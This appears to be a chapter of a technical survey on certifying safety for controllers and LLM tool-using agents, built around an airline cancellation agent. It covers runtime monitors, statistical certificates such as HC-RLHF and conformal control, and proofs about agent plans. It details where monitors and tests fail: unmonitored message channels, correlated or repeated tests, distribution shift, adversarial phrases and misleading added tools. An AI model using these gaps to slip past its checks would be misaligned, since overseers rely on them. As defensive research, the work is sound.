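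In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) penalised large boxes during training. They obtained two policies that behaved almost identically, but one was much easier to verify. In another experiment, the box at step 23 lay inside the box at step 22, which proves that the system stays inside the step-22 box from then on.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) used the same kind of argument to certify five cruise controllers for all time, but the state was only two numbers, the distance to the car in front and the relative speed. In the same paper, a simulated car drove safely in 1,000 sampled runs but failed verification, either because the runs missed a rare collision or because the boxes were too loose.

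Loose bounding boxes remain a problem over long horizons. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026), at five times the original horizon, the regions computed for a simulated drone had a median volume 18.6 times the estimate from dense sampling. Splitting the regions reduced this ratio to 6.2.

In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption of known physics. They learn a model of the system, measure its errors on separate runs and enlarge the boxes to account for them. This makes the guarantee probabilistic. With their settings, the formula cannot certify a probability above about 83%, even if all 2,000 test runs pass, because it subtracts a margin for each source of uncertainty.

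### Distance, continuity and dynamics in software

All these methods use distance, since $h$ measures how much room is left and a box has a width. They also use continuity. A small step can change $h$ only a little, so one calculation can cover infinitely many neighbouring states. Finally, they need to know how actions change the state, from equations, a simulator or a learned model.

Bouvier and colleagues' method shows how these assumptions work together. They place a strip of fixed width in front of the unsafe region and train the policy to push the robot back everywhere in the strip. The robot cannot reach the unsafe region without crossing the strip, so it never gets there. Inside the strip the policy is a linear function plus a constant, which makes it easy to verify that the policy pushes the robot back, after allowing for how far the robot's motion departs from linear. They need a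 deterministic simulator to measure that departure, but they do not need the equations of motion.

A physical system passes through states near the boundary of the safe region before leaving it, but a database can go from a permitted state to a forbidden one in a single step. For example, one call can change reservation RES123 from active to cancelled. Similar actions can also have very different effects. Reservations RES123 and RES124 differ by one character but may belong to different customers. On a Unix computer, the command `rm -r build/*` empties a folder called "build", while `rm -r build/ *`, with one extra space, also deletes the other visible files in the current folder. A developer could define $h$ as 1 for permitted states and −1 for forbidden ones, but this function wouldn't show how close a permitted state is to a violation.

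A barrier filter can replace an unsafe speed with the nearest safe one, but it has no direct equivalent for digital actions. Replacing a forbidden reservation number with the nearest other number would select another customer's booking. A *monitor*, a program that checks each proposed call before it runs, can therefore only refuse the call and let the agent choose again.

The agent also sees little of the state. It has the results of its past calls, but not the rest of the database or what other users are doing to it. Robots have a milder form of this problem, and *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) adapts barrier functions to it. A margin of a few centimetres can account for uncertainty about a robot's position, but no such margin exists for whether a passenger has flown a flight segment, which is either true or false.

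On the other hand, an agent with a fixed set of tools acts through a narrow interface, where a monitor can inspect every call. The log records each call and its result exactly, so nobody has to estimate the trace from noisy sensors. A developer can copy the database, try a cancellation on the copy and see what changes. Many databases can also hold a group of changes open and discard them all if a check fails. (This does not work for an email that has left the building.)

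In software, blocking a cancellation leaves the reservation unchanged, so a monitor can wait until the final call to block it. A moving cart has momentum, so its safety filter has to start slowing it long before it reaches a wall.

### Rules that a single call can break

The airline's constraint therefore applies to traces, and what a checker needs to evaluate such a constraint depends on the rule. In computer science, a *property* is a set of traces, and an agent satisfies the property if every trace it can produce belongs to the set. A property $P$ is a *safety property* if violations are permanent, meaning that every trace outside $P$ has a finite beginning, or *prefix*, that no continuation can bring back into $P$. Ames and colleagues credit the idea to Leslie Lamport, who introduced it in 1977 for proving programs correct, and they treat forward invariance, control theory's notion of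 safety, as a case of it.

The flown-flight rule is a safety property because once the agent cancels RES123 without a valid check, nothing it does later can make the trace acceptable. A monitor can enforce the rule with very little memory. It keeps a list of the reservation numbers for which No-Flown has returned "true", and it blocks any cancellation whose number is not on the list.

Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), calls a machine of this kind a *security automaton*. His simplest example blocks every message after a program has read a file. He then asks what a monitor can enforce if it observes a program's steps and can only stop the program before the next one. The monitor has no access to future steps or to other runs the program might have produced, so it must judge each run by itself. If the steps so far break the rule, it must stop the run, even if later steps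 would have repaired the damage, because the program might end before reaching them. It must also reject any bad run after a finite number of steps. Only safety properties meet these conditions.

A monitor cannot enforce some safety properties. Suppose that no customer may wait more than 60 seconds for access to a record. This is a safety property because a violation happens at a definite moment, but the monitor cannot prevent the violation by halting the program, since time keeps passing. If the limit is 60 program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program.

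Two of Schneider's assumptions matter for agents: that the monitor receives every relevant step, and that the agent cannot alter the monitor's memory. His theory also has the awkward consequence that an agent that does nothing satisfies the flown-flight rule, because ruling out more runs never breaks a safety property.

### Rules about the end of a run

Suppose an agent must read back every file it writes to confirm the contents are intact. Just after a write, the trace of its actions does not yet comply, but one more call to read the file would fix that, so a checker cannot determine whether the agent complied until the run ends.

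Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave a formal definition of such requirements. In a *liveness property*, every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies the property, so it is never too late. The read-back rule qualifies as long as the agent can always make another call and the files remain readable. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property:

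$$P=S\cap L$$

Let $S$ contain every trace whose prefixes can all be extended to a trace in $P$, and let $L$ contain all of $P$ and everything outside $S$. Any trace in both $S$ and $L$ must therefore be in $P$. $S$ is a safety property because every trace outside it has a prefix that cannot be extended to a trace in $P$. $L$ is a liveness property because any finite trace either has a continuation in $P$ or has only continuations outside $S$, and both kinds belong to $L$.

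A monitor can enforce only part of a mixed rule such as "check before each cancellation, and send every customer a confirmation". It can block an unchecked cancellation, but it cannot make the agent send the confirmation, and stopping the agent ensures that the customer won't get one.

Schneider makes the same point with the example of a seller who has taken a payment. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but the seller may do nothing. For the read-back rule, the monitor could block further writes and the final answer until the agent has read back the last file it wrote. This restriction is a safety property, but it is a weaker guarantee because an agent that gives up after a write still complies. A monitor that can make its own calls could do better by reading the file back itself.

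### Rules that compare runs

Another rule might be that one customer's data must not influence a message to another customer. Suppose the agent opens Ana's reservation, which shows a 9:40 departure, and then writes to Ben that his flight leaves at 9:40. The trace does not show whether the agent copied the time from her record or both happen to be on the same plane. To find out, a tester would have to change Ana's departure time, keep everything else the same and see whether Ben's message changes. Because a language model's output is partly random, the tester would also have to hold the randomness fixed or compare how often each message occurs over many runs.

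Schneider argues that no test of single runs can settle whether Ana's data influences the messages to Ben. In the set of all conceivable runs, every departure time for Ana occurs with every possible message to Ben, so her data has no influence on his messages. If we keep only the runs in which Ben's message repeats Ana's departure time, her data clearly influences his messages, even though every remaining run was also in the original set. If the rule against such influence tested each run alone, removing runs could not have broken it.

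Michael Clarkson and Schneider developed a theory of such requirements in *Hyperproperties* (2010). A property is a set of traces, and a *hyperproperty* is a set of sets of traces, so it can express relations between runs. They proved, as a counterpart of the 1985 theorem, that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a safety part and a liveness part, both defined for sets of runs. For an agent without randomness, two runs that differ only in Ana's data and in the message to Ben are enough to expose a leak. A verifier can therefore treat two copies of the agent as one larger program, in which the leak is an ordinary safety violation.

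The limits on averages used in training also apply to sets of runs. For example, if a rule allows improper cancellations in at most 1% of runs, no single run can break it.

Schneider notes that, in practice, a monitor meant to stop leaks enforces a stricter rule on single traces. It could block every message to Ben once the agent has opened Ana's record, but this would also block a harmless warning that the airport is closed. The rule works only if the monitor has a complete list of the ways to send a message. Schneider warns that some of these may be deep inside a system. For the airline agent, a comment field that Ben can read on his booking would also be a way to send him a message.

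### What the user authorised

Suppose an agent must do only what the user authorised. A customer with two trips to Boston writes "cancel my Boston trip", and the agent cancels the one in May. The same trace satisfies the constraint if she meant May and violates it if she meant June. Extra runs would not show whether the agent complied, because only the customer knows which trip she meant.

A developer can replace this rule with one about the trace, which lets the agent cancel a reservation only after the customer has confirmed its number. A monitor can enforce the new rule, and the rule would catch the mistake over Boston if the customer reads the confirmation carefully. But she may confirm a number without checking it, so her recorded "yes" is evidence of what she wants but doesn't prove it.

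| Rule | What a checker needs | Type of rule | What a monitor that only blocks calls can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel only after a valid check | The trace up to the proposed call | Safety property | Enforce it exactly |
| Read back every file written | The trace of the whole run | Liveness property | Block further writes and the final answer until the agent has read the file |
| Keep one customer's data from influencing a message to another | A comparison of runs | Hyperproperty | Block all messages to others after the agent opens the data |
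| Do only what the user authorised | The trace and the user's intention | Outside the trace | Require a recorded confirmation |

### When the action is a program

The monitor can use the name and argument of a call such as Cancel-Resv("RES123") to determine what the call would do. But many agents can also write and run scripts, and a single call that runs a script may contain thousands of operations.

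Suppose an agent may not delete anything outside one folder, and a checker has to approve each script before it runs. No checker can be right about every script. A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 shows that, unless a question about what a program does has the same answer for all programs, no algorithm can answer it correctly for every one. The theorem does not cover questions about how a program's text looks.

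No checker can determine for every script whether it will delete a file outside the folder. Suppose a script runs a program $Q$, which deletes nothing itself, and then deletes a file outside the folder. The script breaks the rule exactly when $Q$ finishes, so a perfect checker could determine whether any such program finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for programs in general.

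A checker that always gives an answer must therefore make mistakes, and a developer can only choose which kind. A *conservative* checker approves a script only if it can prove that the script is harmless, so it rejects some harmless ones. Reachability analysis is conservative in the same way. Kresse and colleagues point out that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, which is one reason verifiers use boxes larger than the set of reachable states.

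Rice's theorem still allows a checker to analyze simple scripts, such as one that prints the date. It also allows a monitor to intercept each file operation while a script runs, because the monitor has to check only the next operation. Schneider describes a version in which a tool inserts the checks into the program before it starts. A monitored script may stop halfway through its work, however, leaving some files changed and others not.

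With *proof-carrying code*, a program comes with a proof that it obeys the rule. Finding such a proof can be very hard, but a simple program can check it. A script without a valid proof doesn't run. This is conservative, since a harmless script may lack a proof.

A developer can avoid the difficulty by giving the agent a more limited language. If the agent can only call named tools with simple arguments, a verifier can check a reservation number by comparing it with a list. The language can also allow a sequence of calls with "if" conditions, as long as it has no loops and the conditions only compare identifiers or test whether a result was true. Each plan then has a finite number of paths, and the verifier can examine them all before the agent acts.

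The restriction makes the agent somewhat less capable, because the agent can no longer write a program for a task the tool designers did not foresee. The restriction is also easy to undo by accident. If one of the tools accepts arbitrary shell commands, the agent can use it to delete files or contact the airline's server, and checking the names of the other tools will not catch this.

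## Statistical certificates for a trained policy

If an agent can use only named tools, a developer can check any single plan, but such checks do not show how often the policy will break a rule. Testing the frozen policy on fresh cases does show how often, but it can take a great many runs, and the result depends on assumptions about where the runs come from.

### A guarantee about the training procedure

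Training depends on random data, and an unlucky sample can produce a policy that only looks safe. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed that the designer of a learning algorithm should guarantee

$$\Pr\bigl(g(\mathrm{alg}(D))\le 0\bigr)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

Here $D$ is the data, alg is the whole procedure that turns data into a policy, and $g$ is positive when that policy breaks the constraint. For the airline agent with a 1% limit, $g$ is the policy's true violation rate minus 0.01. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm with this guarantee *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

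The probability is over the datasets that the developer might have collected and any random numbers used in training, not over the policy's runs. Once training has finished, the policy either meets the 1% limit or does not. With $\delta=0.05$, if 1,000 developers each collected their own data and ran the same algorithm, on average at most 50 of them would get a policy over the limit. So the certificate's 1% is the violation rate that the limit allows, and its 5% is the maximum chance that the procedure returns a policy that exceeds that rate.

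When the data cannot support any policy with enough confidence, a Seldonian algorithm may return "No Solution Found", which counts as safe. Thomas and colleagues point out that this suits tasks where an older system can carry on in the meantime. But because these runs count as safe, the guarantee limits how often the procedure approves a bad policy across all runs, not the share of bad policies among those it approves. Suppose 1,000 developers each train a policy that is slightly over the limit. With $\delta = 0.05$, the test may approve 50 of them, and every policy that goes into service is then over the limit.

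In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. They required that the new dosing policy cause no more low blood sugar than the old one. A standard algorithm, whose reward included a penalty for low blood sugar, often returned a policy that caused more of it. Their algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the old policy with three to six months of data.

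That algorithm was only *quasi-Seldonian*, meaning its confidence bounds are approximate. Bounds that hold for every distribution can require an impractical amount of data, so quasi-Seldonian algorithms may use substitutes such as Student's t-test, which treats the sample average as normally distributed. When violations are rare, this approximation can be very inaccurate.

### HC-RLHF, from data to verdict

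Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the framework to language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, extends Safe RLHF, which limits the average cost during training but gives no guarantee about the result. Both methods use a reward model that scores how helpful an answer is and a cost model that scores how harmful it is. Chittepu and colleagues then proceed in four steps:

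1. They split the prompts into a training set and a safety set.
2. They train the policy on the training set to earn as much reward as possible under a pessimistic cost limit. The average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay at or below a threshold $\tau$. A Lagrange multiplier enforces this, as in ordinary constrained training.
3. The trained policy answers the prompts in the safety set, and the cost model scores the answers. From the average $\bar Z$ and standard deviation $s$ of the $m$ scores, they compute an upper bound on the true average cost:

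$$U=\bar Z+\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$$

4. If $U\le\tau$, they return the policy. Otherwise they return "No Solution Found".

The factor $t_{1-\delta,m-1}$ comes from Student's t distribution. With 4,000 safety prompts and $\delta=0.1$, the bound is only about 0.02 standard deviations above the measured average. Training has to leave a margin of twice this amount for the safety test, plus a term for the noise in each training batch. The extra margin makes the policy more likely to pass, but the guarantee comes entirely from the test.

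The split is essential because the safety prompts then play no part in training, so they count as fresh cases for the final policy.

Chittepu and colleagues trained three small models: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. To measure how often the procedure fails, they ran it 30 times on the smallest model, with 1,000 training prompts, $\tau=0$ and $\delta=0.1$, and it never returned a policy over the limit. Thirty independent trials without a failure would be just enough to support a failure rate below 10% with 95% confidence, but these trials reused data by resampling. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would reject a policy over the limit.

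In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues tested the Llama model at five thresholds, tightening from 0 to −12. Safe RLHF met the three loosest thresholds but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. They ran one trial per threshold, which they acknowledge is too few to estimate a failure rate.

HC-RLHF did not seem to make the models much less helpful. A GPT-4-class model compared answers from the HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF versions of Llama on 100 unseen prompts. The HC-RLHF version won 55 to 30 on helpfulness and 46 to 29 on harmlessness, with ties on the rest. For Qwen2.5-3B, the results were 57 to 29 on helpfulness and 49 to 33 on harmlessness.

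The guarantee covers the cost model's average score, which is not the same as harm. The cost model learns from pairs of answers in which people marked the more harmful one, and its training loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to every score would not change the loss, so a limit of 0 does not mark a fixed border between harmless and harmful. Safe RLHF has extra loss terms that push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it, but HC-RLHF leaves them out. If the cost model underrates some kind of harm, a policy that causes that harm can pass the test no matter how many prompts it uses.

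The airline agent avoids this problem for the flown-flight rule, since a program can read the trace and count improper cancellations exactly. For vaguer rules, a developer may need a language model to judge the runs. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a way to correct for such a judge's mistakes. People label a small set of cases, and the developer uses these to estimate how often the judge catches a real failure and how often it raises a false alarm. The developer then sets a stricter pass mark to allow for both the judge's errors and the uncertainty in the estimates. For example, if a judge is known to catch 80% of violations, and the rate of violations it catches is proven to be at most 1%, then the total violation rate is at most 1.25%.

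### How many clean runs a rare violation requires

The t-test has a serious defect when each run either breaks the rule or does not. If every test run is clean, the average violation rate and the sample standard deviation are both zero, so the upper bound $U$ is also zero, whatever the number of runs. Two clean runs would count as proof that the agent never breaks the rule, although a policy with a 20% violation rate produces two clean runs 64% of the time. Adding runs does not fix this. With 100 runs, a policy at twice the 1% limit would still pass far more than 5% of the time.

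An exact bound avoids this. If the true violation rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to $\delta$:

$$p_{\max}=1-\delta^{1/n}$$

If a policy completes 300 test runs without a failure, the Clopper–Pearson bound, the standard exact bound for a proportion, puts its failure rate at no more than 0.99% with 95% confidence. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying reinforcement-learning policies, gives an example in which about 45 failure-free episodes support a 5% limit with 90% confidence.

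Hoeffding's inequality, which Thomas and colleagues use in their fully Seldonian algorithm, is also valid here but much weaker. For clean runs it gives $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, or 7.1% after 300 runs. It has to hold for any quantity between 0 and 1, so it cannot take advantage of how little a nearly constant result varies. The difference grows as the limit gets stricter:

| Violation rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Clean runs needed, exact bound | Clean runs needed, Hoeffding |
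|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 600 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 150 million |

So certifying that fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs contain an improper cancellation takes almost 30,000 runs without a violation. With a simulated customer and a copy of the database, this is expensive but possible. It is much harder if a person has to play the customer or read each trace.

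A policy that meets the limit can also fail the test. If the true violation rate is 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, the agent has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 runs without a violation. For the same 1% limit, a longer test can allow one violation in 473 runs or two in 628. *CORE-RL* points out that, in general, the number of runs needed rises rapidly as a policy's failure rate approaches the limit. Developers who want a certificate from a practical number of runs therefore need a policy with a violation rate several times below the limit.

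### Using the record of a safe policy

All these tests require running the new policy after training to collect data. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026, ICML), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use data from an older policy instead. They assume that this policy, $\pi_0$, already keeps the average loss at or below a tolerance $\alpha$. The new policy, $\pi_t$, earns more reward but might be unsafe, so the method determines how far the agent may move from $\pi_0$ towards $\pi_t$.

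The control is a cap $\beta$ on the *likelihood ratio*, the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's. In a situation $x$, the agent takes action $a$ with probability

$$\pi_t^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\ \propto\ \min\bigl(\pi_t(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\bigr)$$

Suppose the old airline policy runs the flown-flight check 98% of the time and cancels without a check 2% of the time. The new policy runs the check 70% of the time and cancels without it 30% of the time, which is 15 times as often. With $\beta=2$, the cap reduces the 30% to 4% and leaves the 70% alone. Scaling these numbers up to add to 100% gives an agent that cancels without a check 5.4% of the time. A small $\beta$ gives the old policy and a large one gives the new policy.

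To choose $\beta$, the method reuses the old policy's runs to estimate the capped policy's risk. If the capped policy is twice as likely as the old one to take a recorded action, that action counts double. The search starts from the smallest cap and increases it, stopping at the first cap whose estimated risk exceeds $\alpha$ and keeping the one before it. Prinster and colleagues explain that estimating the risk of every cap and picking the largest that looks safe would favour caps whose risk the data happened to understate.

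The estimate also includes one imaginary future case with the worst possible loss. This is typical of *conformal* methods, which treat the next case as interchangeable with the recorded ones after reweighting. With equal weights, losses between 0 and 1, and $n$ clean records, the estimated risk is $1/(n+1)$, so 99 clean records are enough for a 1% tolerance. The exact test needed 299 because it gives a stronger guarantee. Its bound fails for at most 5% of possible test samples, whereas the conformal guarantee holds only on average over the recorded data and the next case.

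For a loss between 0 and $B$, the theorem is

$$\mathbb E[L_t]\ \le\ \alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\epsilon$$

where $L_t$ is the loss of the new action and $\epsilon$ measures how much the chosen cap changes, in relative terms, when one record is replaced. With $\alpha=0.01$, $B=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the bound is 1.99%, so a slightly unstable choice of cap can double the permitted risk. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute. Prinster and colleagues estimate them, and the guarantee for what they ran is to that extent approximate.

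They report three main experiments:

- In medical question answering, they removed doubtful claims from a language model's answers to limit the share of false claims among those that remained. This tested a related method that adjusts a filter and leaves the policy alone. It kept the share at or below each target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives.
- In active learning, a statistical model chose which records to learn from in three datasets, about robot arms, aerofoils and health care. The method held the rate of forbidden choices to the target of 20% while the prediction error fell.
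- In a test that imitates the design of biological molecules, a language model with 14 million weights proposed sequences of 32 symbols. Without control, over 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

None of these is an agent that uses software tools, and tolerances of 20% or 60% are far looser than an airline would accept. Applying the method to such an agent would also create a problem with long runs.

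The ratio of a run's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one is the product of the ratios for its separate calls, because the customer's replies and the database's results contribute the same factors under both policies and cancel out. Suppose the new policy is never more than 1.2 times as likely as the old one to make any given call. Over 20 calls, the ratio for the whole run can reach $1.2^{20}\approx 38$. If the old policy breaks the rule in at most 0.1% of runs, the best bound that follows for the new one is about 3.8%. To guarantee a ratio below 2 for the run, each call's ratio would have to stay below about 1.035, which leaves the new policy little room to improve on the old one.

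The true risk may be much lower than this worst case, and the method estimates it from weighted data. However, large weights increase the number of records needed. If the hypothetical future case can have a weight of 38 while the recorded runs have an average weight of 1, a 1% tolerance requires about 3,800 clean records instead of 99. The developer also cannot cap the ratio for whole runs by drawing a run from the new policy and discarding it if the ratio is too high, because the agent has already acted by then, for example by cancelling the ticket.

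Work closer to software agents limits the risk from individual actions. *CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to an agent that operates a mobile phone's screen, to cap the rate of harmful actions among those the agent carries out. A 1% limit per action still allows a harmful action in up to 20% of runs with 20 actions.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) points out that errors in a rare but critical argument of a call, such as a message's recipient or an account number, can also disappear in an average over all the arguments. It therefore calibrates each kind of argument separately. By the same arithmetic as before, each kind then needs at least 99 clean examples of its own for a 1% limit.

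### Choosing an action under a probability limit

The method in *Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also intervenes at each action, but it estimates whether the particular action is safe. A model proposes several candidates, and a second network, the safety classifier, labels each as safe or unsafe. An optimiser then picks the best candidate whose estimated probability of being unsafe is below a limit. This kind of limit on the probability of a violation is called a *chance constraint*. If no candidate meets it, the agent takes a default action that the developer has declared safe, such as braking or declining to answer.

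The probability comes from Bayes' rule and a set of examples with known labels. Suppose 1% of the airline agent's proposed cancellations are improper, and the classifier labels 2% of improper cancellations and 95% of proper ones as safe. The probability that a cancellation labelled safe is improper is then

$$\frac{0.01\times 0.02}{0.01\times 0.02+0.99\times 0.95}\approx 0.02\%$$

which is well under a limit of 0.1%. But the user has to supply the initial 1%. If 10% of proposed cancellations are really improper, the result is 0.23% and the action should not go ahead.

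Kim and colleagues use the same labelled examples for training and for these estimates, which would normally make the classifier look better than it is. They compensate by overestimating the risk. The correction assumes that similar inputs produce similar outputs in the network, and its size depends on how densely the examples cover the possible inputs.

In a Safety Gym navigation task with five million safe and five million unsafe examples, their agent had three collisions in 10 million actions. A standard Lagrangian method had 1,000 to 3,000 at the same reward. If we count each episode of 1,000 actions as a run, at most three of the 10,000 runs had a collision, which would put the rate per run below about 0.08% with 95% confidence. In a text experiment, a language model wrote 16 candidate answers to each prompt, and the share of harmful answers stayed below the chosen limits. A learned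 cost model supplied the labels in that experiment, so the result has the same weakness as HC-RLHF's.

It is less clear that the theory would help a software agent. Kim and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed for an error rate $\alpha$ is at most proportional to $\alpha^{-2n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions of the input. With only 10 dimensions, halving the error rate multiplies this bound by about a million, and a conversation has far more than 10. The assumption about similar inputs is also awkward, because changing one character in a reservation number can turn a proper cancellation into an improper one.

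### Four assumptions about the test

The exact bound for 300 clean runs assumes that the runs are independent. Developers often test an agent several times on each task, and *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that five attempts at the same booking task tend to succeed or fail together. If 300 runs consist of six attempts at each of 50 airline tasks, and the attempts at a task always agree, they provide only as much evidence as 50 runs, and the upper bound is 5.8% instead of 1%. Keeping one run per task restores the guarantee, but the paper finds that this and similar corrections certify almost nothing with realistic numbers of tasks. The remedy is to test on more tasks and to give each run a fresh copy of the database, so that a cancellation in one run cannot affect the next.

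*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) goes further and argues that standard sampling theory does not directly apply to language-model agents, because each step depends on the previous ones and identical instructions can lead to different plans. The dependence between steps is a good reason not to count them as separate tests, but a developer can still count whole runs, and the bound allows for random variation between runs. The paper is right that updating the model makes the old estimates unusable.

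The mix of tasks also has to stay the same between test and service. Suppose 0.5% of test customers make a kind of request that always leads the agent to break the rule. There is a 22% chance that 300 test runs contain no such request. If these customers later make up 5% of the traffic, the agent will break the rule in 5% of runs. Chittepu and colleagues accept this limit on their own guarantee, which assumes that prompts in service have the same distribution as those in training. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies certificates for agents with dangerous capabilities, similarly stresses that such certificates depend on assumptions about how test evidence carries over, and that audits do not test these assumptions.

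An agent's violation rate can even depend on when a task comes in a session. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) presented 400 safety threats after different numbers of ordinary tasks and found that agents were least safe at the start of a session. A developer who tests the airline agent only in the middle of long sessions could therefore certify a violation rate that is too low for new sessions.

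An adversary can deliberately break the assumption that the inputs an agent meets in use resemble those it was tested on. If the agent breaks a rule only when a customer uses one unusual phrase, random tests will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds the phrase can use it every time. Yeon and Chaudhary (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, measured how well agents choose tools when outsiders can add misleading ones to the list. In some of these settings, the upper bound on the share of correct choices fell to about 20%, far below the lower bound for a clean list. Their bounds apply to a fixed distribution of added tools, but a real attacker can change tactics after seeing the defence.

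A developer can search for such cases before an attacker does. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, had a language model generate sequences of tool calls and user scenarios, and found unsafe patterns that existing benchmarks did not cover. This kind of search finds faults well, but its cases are not a random sample of real traffic, so a developer cannot estimate the violation rate from a search that finds no faults.

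Finally, the developer must test only one candidate, and only once. Suppose 20 versions of the airline policy each have a violation rate of exactly 1%, and the developer tests them on separate sets of 300 runs until one passes. The chance that at least one passes is about 63%. To keep the overall error at 5%, each test should use $\delta=0.05/20$, which raises the requirement from 299 clean runs to 597. This increase is modest, but the correction works only if the developer counts every version tested.

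Extending a test after a bad result causes a similar error. Suppose the developer plans 299 runs, sees one violation and continues to 473, where one violation is acceptable. Each rule is valid by itself, but together they pass a policy with a 1% violation rate 7.6% of the time. *CORE-RL* recommends adding runs only while a certificate still looks achievable, which requires a bound that stays valid when the developer checks the data repeatedly. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) gives such a bound for language models that choose whether to answer or abstain. On a stream of medical exam questions with a 30% error limit, its model answered 90.9% of the questions, and the running error rate stayed within the limit in all 20 repetitions.

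## Proofs about an agent's plan

Tests can only give a likely upper bound on how often the airline agent breaks the flown-flight rule, and only for customers who resemble those in the test. A proof could rule out a violation for every customer and every reservation, but nobody can yet prove this about the language model itself. The neural controllers that Wu and colleagues verified took at most 12 numbers as input, whereas a language model reads thousands of words at a time and has billions of weights.

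Researchers therefore have the model write something much smaller, such as a plan or a short program, and use a verifier to prove that it obeys the rules. The verifier doesn't need the model's weights, so the method also works for commercial models that a developer can only reach over the internet. However, each proof covers only one plan, so if the model writes a different plan for the next customer, that plan needs its own proof.

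### Contracts and verification conditions

In Soteria, the system that He and colleagues built, a proof starts from descriptions of the tools, called *tool contracts*. Each contract has a *precondition*, which must be true before the agent calls the tool, and a *postcondition*, which will be true afterwards. For example, a payment tool's contract may require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee that the tool returns a confirmation number. A contract covers one call at a time, so Soteria also needs rules such as the flown-flight rule, which relates a cancellation to an earlier check.

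The model writes its plan in a small language designed for the purpose. The plan is a set of states joined by transitions. A transition can call a tool, and it may have a *guard*, a condition that must be true before the agent can take it. He and colleagues give this plan for cancelling reservation RES123, simplified so that a booking less than a day old is the only ground for cancellation:

| State | Tool call or guard | Next state |
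|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | resv = Get-Resv(rid) | CHECK_AGE |
| CHECK_AGE | hrs = Hours-Diff(resv.ts, time) | CHECK_RULES |
| CHECK_RULES | if hrs ≤ 24 | DO_CANCEL |
| CHECK_RULES | otherwise | NOT_PERMITTED |
| DO_CANCEL | res = Cancel-Resv(rid, reason) | DONE |

The plan looks reasonable but omits the flown-flight check. To find such errors, Soteria automatically derives logical statements from the plan, called *verification conditions*. If they are all true, the plan has the properties the developer wants. An automated verifier called Dafny then tries to prove them.

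The verifier does not try out particular reservations. At each state $s$ it keeps a formula $\Sigma(s)$, the *symbolic state*, which describes every combination of values that the plan's variables could have there. Each tool call adds the tool's postcondition $Q$ to the formula, and each branch adds its guard. On the branch that cancels, the result is

$$\Sigma(\text{DO\_CANCEL})\;=\;Q_{\text{Get-Resv}}\wedge Q_{\text{Hours-Diff}}\wedge hrs\le 24$$

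Where two branches meet again, the verifier joins their formulas with "or".

The verification conditions for contracts require that $\Sigma(s)$, together with any guard, implies the precondition of the tool that the plan calls next. Other conditions require that the plan cannot get stuck. At CHECK_RULES, every possible value of hrs must satisfy one of the guards, and it does because the guards are "at most 24" and "more than 24". If the model had written "less than 24" and "more than 24", the verifier would reject the plan because a booking exactly 24 hours old, a case that a tester could easily miss, would satisfy neither guard.

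### The failed proof and the repair

The flown-flight rule is about the order of calls, so the verifier also needs a record of them. Soteria adds a step counter and a log for each tool that the rules mention. These exist only inside the proof. Let $C$ be the log of calls to Cancel-Resv and $N$ the log of calls to No-Flown. At every final state, the rule becomes

$$\forall i<|C|.\ \exists j<|N|.\quad N_j.\mathrm{step}<C_i.\mathrm{step}\ \wedge\ N_j.\mathrm{rid}=C_i.\mathrm{rid}\ \wedge\ N_j.\mathrm{result}=\text{true}$$

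At NOT_PERMITTED, $C$ is empty, so the condition holds. At DONE, $C$ has one entry and $N$ has none, so there is no $j$ to choose and the proof fails. Soteria rejects the plan before the agent calls any tool and reports to the model which rule caused the failure. The model can then retry up to eight times.

The repaired plan must call No-Flown and also stop if the result is "false", because the rule requires "true". On the branch that continues, the symbolic state records that the result was "true". The new call comes after the lookup, so the log has No-Flown at step 1 and Cancel-Resv at step 3, both for the same reservation number. The condition now holds for every reservation number and every booking time.

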